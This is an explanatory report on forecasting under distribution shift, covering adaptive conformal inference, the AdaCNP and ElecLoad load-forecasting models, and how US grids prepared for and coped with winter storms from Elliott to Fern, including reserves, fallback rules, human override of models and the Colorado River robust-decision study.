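Even when a model's forecasts are not yet accurate, it may still be possible to estimate how large their errors will be. Conformal inference uses past errors to build a range around each forecast. For example, if 90% of a model's past errors were below 3 GW, a range of 3 GW on either side of the forecast should contain about 90% of future outcomes. This works if past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. A distribution shift breaks that assumption.

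Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the range after every outcome. The method has a target share of misses, α, and a working error level, αₜ, which sets the width of the next range. Its update rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

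Suppose a crisis begins when the working level is 0.1. After one miss, the level falls to 0.055, so the next range is wide enough to cover 94.5% of past errors. After a second miss, it falls to 0.01, and the range covers 99%. A third miss takes it below zero, and the method gives an infinitely wide range for the next seven forecasts. Those forecasts cannot miss, but they don't help a hospital decide how many beds to open.

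Gibbs and Candès proved that the share of misses approaches the target over time, however the data change. After T forecasts, the difference is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting level. In the example, this comes to 19/T. After a year of daily forecasts, the share of misses must be between about 5% and 15%. After 30 days it could still be anywhere up to 73%, so the guarantee says very little about the first month of a crisis. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their own tests, it could be as high as 60% even after a year. A larger step adapts faster but makes the ranges fluctuate more.

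The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over the whole series, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes is weaker than the usual guarantee for exchangeable data. The ranges could contain the outcome on every mild day but miss it on every stormy one. A forecaster could even meet the target by giving an infinite range on nine days out of ten and an empty range on the tenth.

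The method did better than this worst case suggests. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the volatility of 12 stocks, and it kept the share of misses close to 10% for all of them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the adaptive ranges remained reliable during the 2008 financial crisis, while ranges that did not adapt failed. But they averaged the results over about two years at a time, which could hide a bad month. The method also did much worse when they measured errors in absolute terms instead of relative to the volatility the model expected, so planners still need a reasonable model of how errors grow in difficult conditions.

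### New forecasting methods from 2026

Other researchers try to make better use of past extremes, so that the model does not need to learn from the present one. AdaCNP, which Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, developed for days with extreme electricity demand, gives each past case a score sᵢ for its similarity to the day ahead and a weight of

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

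A lower τ concentrates the weight on the most similar cases. Suppose a record contains three extreme days with a score of 3 and 97 ordinary days with a score of 0. A plain average gives the extreme days 3% of the weight. With τ = 1 they receive 38%, and with τ = 0.5 they receive 93%. The model can shift the weights this way for a new extreme day without retraining.

The measured improvement is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. In the summary, Hu and colleagues report that AdaCNP reduced the squared error by 22% compared with the strongest alternative. Their detailed results show reductions of about 4% on data from PJM (an error of 0.95 against 0.99 for the best alternative) and about 9% on data from a North American utility (0.10 against 0.11). The error margins on the PJM results also overlap. Most of the alternatives were closely related neural networks, so the test does not show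 whether AdaCNP would beat the methods that grid operators use.

AdaCNP might have helped PJM in Winter Storm Elliott if its archive had included the cold days of January 2014. But Hu and colleagues classified a day as extreme if its demand curve differed greatly from those of the seven days before and after it, so a day in the middle of a long cold spell might not qualify. If the archive contains no similar case, the method has no useful example to weight more heavily.

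Another system, *ElecLoad*, also uses weather alerts and event notices. On 23 June 2026, for example, many people in the United Kingdom watched England's World Cup match during a heatwave with fans or air conditioners running, so two causes of higher demand overlapped. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained the system's language model to predict which events will affect demand and when. It then forecasts the whole period at once or in up to four parts, checks the results and can revise them up to twice.

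ElecLoad ranked first in 13 of 22 comparisons with 14 other methods, and second in another six. On grids in Australia and Texas that were not in its training data, it ranked between second and fourth. In Texas, its day-ahead error was 4.33%, compared with 3.99% for TimesFM-3, a general forecasting model. The results on unfamiliar grids are more relevant to a crisis, but testing a model on a new grid in ordinary weather doesn't show how it would perform on a familiar grid in an unprecedented storm.

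The researchers also compared ElecLoad with a version that received no event text. These are the errors on the PJM data.

| Events during the forecast period | Without event text | With event text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41% | 2.63% |
| One relevant event | 3.57% | 3.12% |
| Several relevant events | 4.63% | 3.69% |
| Irrelevant events only | 3.83% | 3.26% |

The text helped most when several relevant events overlapped, although errors were still highest in those cases. It also reduced the error when none of the events was relevant, so the information in the notices may not explain the whole improvement.

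A model that reads announcements could react before any outcome data arrive. A lockdown announcement shows when behaviour will change, but estimating how much it will change still requires a comparable case, such as Italy's experience a week earlier.

### When adaptation comes too late or goes wrong

All methods that learn from errors have to wait for outcomes. If a hospital confirms diagnoses two weeks after patients arrive, an adaptive range cannot widen in the first two weeks after a shift, even if every forecast misses. A daily CUSUM check that needs six readings would raise its alarm almost three weeks after the shift. Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes as an open problem for their method. Forecasters can sometimes use an earlier signal, such as admissions instead of deaths, but a crisis may also change how the signal relates to the outcome.

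Fast adaptation is also harmful if the shock soon passes. Suppose demand falls by 6 GW and a model corrects half of its latest error each day. If demand returns to normal after one day, the next forecast is 3 GW too low. A model that corrects only a tenth of its error would be 0.6 GW too low. But if the fall is permanent, the slower model's forecast is still 4.4 GW too high after three days, compared with 0.75 GW for the faster one. Nobody can tell from the first day's error alone whether the shock will last. People can make the same mistake, as PJM's forecasters did during Elliott when they read too much into one morning's low demand.

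Corrupted data can mislead an adaptive model more than a fixed one. If a communications fault removes a tenth of a grid's demand from the records, a fixed model's errors will stay large until someone investigates. An adaptive model will learn the lower level within days, and its errors against those records will shrink even though its forecasts are now 10% too low. An operator can reduce this risk by comparing the data with an independent source, such as power station output, before the model updates. This check takes time, but it also helps when the fault is in the forecasting software, as it was in Texas in December 2022.

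Some disasters end before adapting a model can help. French forecasters had weeks during the lockdown to improve their models. During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM had to give 72 hours' notice to recall power stations from maintenance, so even if a model had learned everything about the storm from its first day, PJM could not have brought those stations back by the next morning.

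## What should planners keep in reserve when models may be wrong?

Planners can protect a system against forecast errors without knowing what those errors will be. They can keep spare capacity, stop failures from spreading, write simple fallback rules and train staff to overrule a model. These measures cost money in ordinary years, and they can still fail if they depend on the same assumptions as the forecast. US grid operators relied more on such measures after Winter Storm Elliott, and they got through severe cold in January 2025 and early 2026 without cutting customers off. But better preparation only partly explains this, because the cold of January 2025 arrived less suddenly than Elliott's and the main storm of 2026 was milder than forecast.

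### Slack

Slack covers a shortage whatever its cause, up to a certain size, and it also keeps delays short. Suppose that power lines fail at random, one crew does all the repairs, and repair times follow an exponential distribution with an average of one hour. If the crew is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before work starts is ρ/(1 − ρ) hours, which is four hours when the crew is busy 80% of the time and nine hours at 90%. If faults become 10% more frequent, a crew that was busy 80% of the time is now busy 88% of the time, and the average wait rises to about seven hours. A crew that was busy 90% of the time is now busy 99% of the time, and the average wait grows towards 99 hours if the surge lasts.

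Reserves protect much less when they can all fail together. Before Winter Storm Elliott, PJM had 28% more capacity than it expected to need at the winter peak. Willson reports that this reserve margin led NERC to predict no major winter problems there. PJM then lost about 24% of its capacity. A grid with 128 units of capacity for a peak of 100 would have only about 97 left after such a loss. PJM avoided blackouts, but it had to ask customers to save power.

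Gas plants accounted for 63% of the unplanned outages in Winter Storm Elliott, according to Goggin's (2026) testimony to Congress. A second gas plant is a poor backup for the first if the same cold freezes the wells that supply both, so some owners are adding another fuel. POWER Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* describes Oglethorpe Power's plan to let four gas turbines in Georgia also burn diesel, with enough diesel on site to run them at full load for about 70 hours.

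Seventy hours may not be enough in a long cold spell. New England had 19 days of arctic air from 23 January 2026, and it needed a lot of fuel but not exceptional capacity. ISO Newswire's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026) puts the highest demand at 20,182 MW, only slightly above the pre-winter forecast for normal conditions. For several days, all the region's gas-fired generation relied on scheduled supplies of liquefied gas. A planner who counted only megawatts at the peak hour would have missed this weakness.

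### Separable parts

Slack makes a shortage less likely, and being able to disconnect parts of a system limits the damage if one occurs. During Winter Storm Elliott, operators cut off some customers to keep the frequency of the eastern grid stable, according to *Winter System Performance* by the consulting firm ScottMadden. An uncontrolled collapse could have affected far more people.

Parts of a system that look separate may depend on one another. If an operator cuts power to a compressor that pumps gas to a power station, the electricity shortage gets worse. A standard that FERC approved in February 2024 therefore requires operators to give priority to keeping critical gas facilities supplied when they cut power to customers.

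Separation also makes it harder for neighbours to help one another. Suppose demand in each of four regions has a standard deviation of 5 units, and each region wants to limit the chance of a shortage to 5%. Without sharing, each region needs a reserve of 8.2 units (1.645 × 5), or 33 in total. If demand varies independently, the combined standard deviation is 10 and a shared reserve of about 16 units is enough. But if one storm raises demand everywhere at once, the combined standard deviation is 20 and the regions need all 33 units even if they share.

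During Winter Storm Elliott, TVA's neighbours soon needed their own power. But in January 2025, PJM sent 7,650 MW to its neighbours while meeting its own record winter demand, according to FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025).

Local generators offer a compromise, because a building can use the grid on ordinary days and its own power in an emergency. Early in 2026, more than 100 local entities used backup power under federal emergency orders, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms*. In Florida, hundreds of supermarkets ran their own generators. Owners have to buy and maintain equipment that stands idle most of the year, and the same disaster can disable both the generators and the main supply, as happened at Fukushima.

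### Fallback rules and human override

A fallback rule replaces the optimiser's plan with a cautious one when a condition set in advance is met. Before the cold of January 2025, TVA switched on every available unit. It also kept generators running at low output when turning them off would have been cheaper, because a plant already running does not have to start in the cold. These steps protect against failed starts and demand forecasts that are too low, but not against a loss of fuel.

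On Friday 17 January 2025, PJM scheduled many gas plants for the period until the following Wednesday. This encouraged their owners to buy fuel before the holiday weekend, when gas is harder to obtain. PJM had to base the schedule on five-day demand forecasts, so even this precaution depended partly on a model.

Planners need a trigger for precautions that does not come from the model that may be wrong. If an operator takes precautions only when the model forecasts extreme demand, it will take none when that forecast is far too low. A safer trigger would be a weather forecast colder than any day in the model's training data.

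The cost of keeping reserves can be modest. The grid operator PJM spent $53.5 million on cautious scheduling during a storm in January 2024, according to RTO Insider's *Winter Storm Gerri*. That is less than a dollar for each of the 65 million people PJM serves.

No set of rules covers every case, so staff need the authority to set a model aside and practice in doing so. The Southeastern Reliability Coordinator, which oversees part of the region's grid, doubled its operating staff before the January 2025 storms. A grid operator in its area holds a yearly drill with simulated emergencies. The coordinator's day-ahead forecast error at peak demand fell from 4.7% during Winter Storm Elliott to 0.5% in January 2025. It told FERC and NERC that staff experience contributed most to the improvement, though forecasters had also added wind speed to their models.

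Letting staff override a model adds staffing and training costs, and staff can make mistakes, as PJM's forecasters did when they misread one morning's low demand during Winter Storm Elliott. An operator can limit the harm by giving staff more freedom to add reserves than to remove them, since too much generation usually does less harm than too little.

### Robust decision making

Planners still have to decide how much protection to buy. Distributionally robust optimisation finds the best plan for a given set of probability distributions. Robust decision making instead starts with a plan and looks for the conditions in which it fails. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research institute, set out this second method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

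Planners first agree on their goals, the measures they could take, the main uncertainties and a model that connects them. A computer then tests each candidate plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without assuming how likely each one is. Next, an algorithm searches for a simple description of the futures in which the plan fails. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and a certain level of drought occurs in 180, including 150 of the failures. As a description of the failures, that level of drought has a coverage of 75% (it occurs in 150 of the 200 failures) and a density of 83% (the plan fails in 150 of the 180 futures with such a drought). The planners then revise the plan to cope with such droughts and test it again.

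The utility in the capacity example could define failure as a chance of shortage above 20% in any year. Its original capacity of 108.2 units fails if average demand rises from 100 to more than 104, or if the standard deviation doubles to 10 while the average stays the same. With 119.4 units, the plan fails only if the average exceeds 115, or 111 if the standard deviation has doubled. The managers can work this out without estimating how likely any of these changes is, then check whether planned housing and data centres might raise average demand that much.

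RAND used the method in a study of the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the river's main dams, and the seven states that share the river completed the study in 2012. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013), by David Groves and colleagues, describes RAND's part in the study. The RAND team combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of reservoir rules, giving 23,508 futures up to 2060. The flow sequences came from river gauges, tree rings and climate models, so they included droughts worse than any in the gauge record.

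In one type of failure, Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, fell below 1,000 feet above sea level. This typically happened when the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year overall and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Such conditions were within the historical record, so the reservoir was at risk even without climate change. For the upper states to fail to send enough water downstream, conditions typically had to be drier, with flow averaging below 13.8 million overall and below 11.2 million during an eight-year drought.

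The researchers then tested four packages of measures, such as water conservation, reuse and desalination. In the model, the states added measures only when warning signs appeared, such as a low reservoir. All four packages reduced failures, but none prevented them all. They would cost roughly $2.5–3.5 billion a year by 2035. Some measures, such as saving water in cities, were needed in most futures, so the states could start on them without agreeing on a forecast.

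The warning has since proved correct. The river's flow averaged between 12 and 13 million acre-feet a year from 2000 to the early 2020s, and in July 2022 Lake Mead fell to about 1,040 feet, its lowest level since it first filled. Knowing about the danger did not settle how the states should share the cuts. The method also relies on people to define failure and, like robust optimisation, covers only the futures they include.

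### New grid rules since Elliott

By the time of Winter Storm Elliott, there had been little progress on many of the recommendations from the investigation into Winter Storm Uri. ScottMadden notes that frozen instruments and frozen thin pipes connected to them, a problem already known from Uri, accounted for 42% of the generation lost to freezing in Elliott.

The main standard for power plants, EOP-012, is in its third version, which took effect on 1 October 2025. POWER Magazine reports that the standard gives owners up to 24 months to repair existing freeze protection and 48 months to install new protection. Plants that start commercial operation from October 2027 must be able to run at their design temperature from the first day.

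Owners calculate this design temperature from the hourly temperatures for every December, January and February since 2000. It is the level that only 0.2% of those hours fall below. A winter has about 2,160 hours, so an average of about four hours a year are colder, or about 100 between 2000 and 2022. Knoxville, Tennessee, spent about 25 hours below its design temperature in Elliott alone. Brad Burns of EPRI, an electricity research institute, therefore treats the figure as a minimum and advises owners that they may need to prepare for colder weather.

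In February 2025 FERC approved a standard that requires transmission planners to assess extreme heat and extreme cold at least every five years. Patel (2026), in *From Tail Risk to Design Baseline*, reports that planners now assume extreme heat will occur. The Midwestern grid operator MISO sizes its short-term reserves to cover 99.7% of the forecast errors it considers possible. If it bases that estimate on past errors, the reserve will be too small for an error unlike any before.

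The gas system has fewer obligations. Freeze protection for wells and pipelines remains voluntary in most of North America. A FERC rule of May 2026 requires interstate pipelines to publish more information about gas deliveries to power plants, but not to protect their equipment from the cold.

### Did grids cope better with later cold spells?

The US grid's peak output was higher in January 2025 than during Winter Storm Elliott, and fewer plants went offline. The table uses figures from FERC and NERC.

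| | Elliott, December 2022 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period studied | 6 days | 22 days |
| Highest national generation in one hour | 633 GW | 678 GW |
| Wind power in that hour | 46 GW | 76 GW |
| Most generation lost at once, eastern grid | 90,500 MW | 57,396 MW |
| Demand that operators cut off | 5,400 MW | None |
| Largest day-ahead underestimate of demand | 12.5% | 9.2% |
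| Average 12-hour temperature drop, Southeast | 35°F (20°C) | 18°F (10°C) |

Lost generation in the eastern grid fell by 37%, even though the 2025 figure covers a larger area. In Texas, it fell by 59% compared with Uri, from 34,290 to 13,990 MW.

But temperatures in the Southeast dropped only about half as far in 12 hours as they had in Elliott. In Texas, freezing weather lasted less than two days on average in the coldest storm of January 2025 and more than six in Uri. PJM and the New York and New England operators compared the conditions to those of a winter without a major storm.

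The causes of the outages suggest that freeze protection helped. Freezing caused 18% of them, compared with 44% in Uri. But owners had reported a cause for only 42% of the outages, and milder cold would also have reduced freezing's share. Other changes also helped, including earlier scheduling, better forecasts, batteries and stronger wind output.

Winter Storm Fern, which began on 23 January 2026, and the cold that followed were a harder test for PJM. Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026) reports that the grid operator called it the worst sustained cold since the 1990s. Demand peaked at 140,049 MW on 29 January, about 4,000 MW above the peak in Elliott. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *'Real Questions About Winter Performance' as Cold Triggers Power Plant Outages* (2026) reports that PJM had 21,000 MW of generation out of action on 25 January. That is less than half the 47,000 MW it lost on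 Christmas Eve 2022. PJM served more demand with fewer failures, which is better evidence of improvement than the national totals.

Texas got through Fern without declaring an emergency or asking customers to save power, according to ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026). A federal review in September 2026 found that outages across the country were similar in size to those of January 2025. FERC credited earlier recommendations, the new standards and emergency orders that made more plants available. Transfers between regions were also key, as Howland (2026) reports in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*.

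NERC's president, Jim Robb, called Fern a near miss. In *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), he said operators had declared 26 energy emergencies, two of them at the highest level. The storm was less cold than forecast, and school and business closures reduced demand. About a million people still lost power because ice brought trees down on local lines, and reserve generation cannot prevent such outages.

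Another reason for caution is that FERC and NERC were judging the effects of their own recommendations. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FERC and NERC Review of Winter Storm Gas Failures Lacks Transparency* criticised their review of the January 2024 storms for leaving out key details. NERC (2025) found that outages over the whole winter of 2024–25 were consistent with past performance. The seasonal figure includes many mild days, so it is compatible with the improvement in January, but it suggests that plants had not become more reliable in general.

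Earlier storms show how a few good results can mislead. Slides by FERC staff, which Heins reposted in *NEWS PRESENTATION*, put lost generation at 29,700 MW in the cold of 2011, 19,500 MW in 2014 and 15,800 MW in 2018. An observer in 2018 might have concluded from this decline that the industry was better prepared, even though the storms struck different areas. Losses then rose to 61,300 MW in Uri and 90,500 MW in Elliott. A fairer test would compare how often the same plants fail at the same temperature before and after their owners add protection.

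### Is the protection worth its cost?

Customers pay for slack every year but may need it only once in a decade. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the type of slack. If each megawatt-hour of unmet demand costs customers $10,000, the $53.5 million that PJM spent on cautious scheduling would pay for itself by preventing 5,350 megawatt-hours of cuts, equivalent to about one hour of cuts on the scale of Winter Storm Elliott.

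Keeping old plants open is much more expensive. Newsday cites an estimate by the consulting firm Grid Strategies that preventing US coal plants from retiring over the next three years could cost at least $3 billion a year. To justify that cost on the same assumption, the plants would need to prevent 300,000 megawatt-hours of power cuts every year, or about 56 hours of cuts at the scale of Elliott. Grid Strategies has a position in this debate, and its *Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission and Diverse Generation* argues for other investments. Robb noted that, according to grid operators, plants running under emergency orders contributed materially during Fern. That supports keeping some of them for emergencies, but not all.

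Temporary slack is often cheaper than permanent slack. When a storm approaches, an operator can postpone maintenance or bring in extra staff for a week. But the operator needs some warning, and these measures cannot make up for missing fuel tanks or insulation.

Staff also judge by past experience, so relying on them still means depending on history. An operator who has seen ten mild holidays may expect an eleventh. Drills can partly correct this if they include events nobody on the shift has lived through, such as a two-week freeze with a broken pipeline. Drills that repeat Winter Storm Elliott every year will mainly prepare staff for another storm like it.

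The new standards may have the same fault. A design temperature based on data since 2000 leaves out December 1989, when Texas had a more severe cold spell than Uri. Using a short record is partly justified, because winters have warmed and old extremes may have become less likely. But Knoxville's 25 hours in 2022 show that it can be too lenient. Owners must recalculate the temperature at least every five years, so the data will now include Elliott, but that storm has already done its damage. Using the whole record or adding a fixed margin would reduce this problem, though insulation would cost more.

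The next shortage may begin with rising demand or limits on pipelines and power lines rather than with frozen plants. In its assessment for the winter of 2025–26, NERC found that peak demand had risen by 20,200 MW in a year, while resources had grown by only 9,400 MW. Most of the added resources were batteries and customers who agree to use less, and both may provide less help in a long cold spell. In November 2026, NERC reported that most generators were ready for extreme cold (Walton, 2026, *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain*). In its outlook for the coming winter, it instead warned parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England about limits on pipelines and power lines (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).
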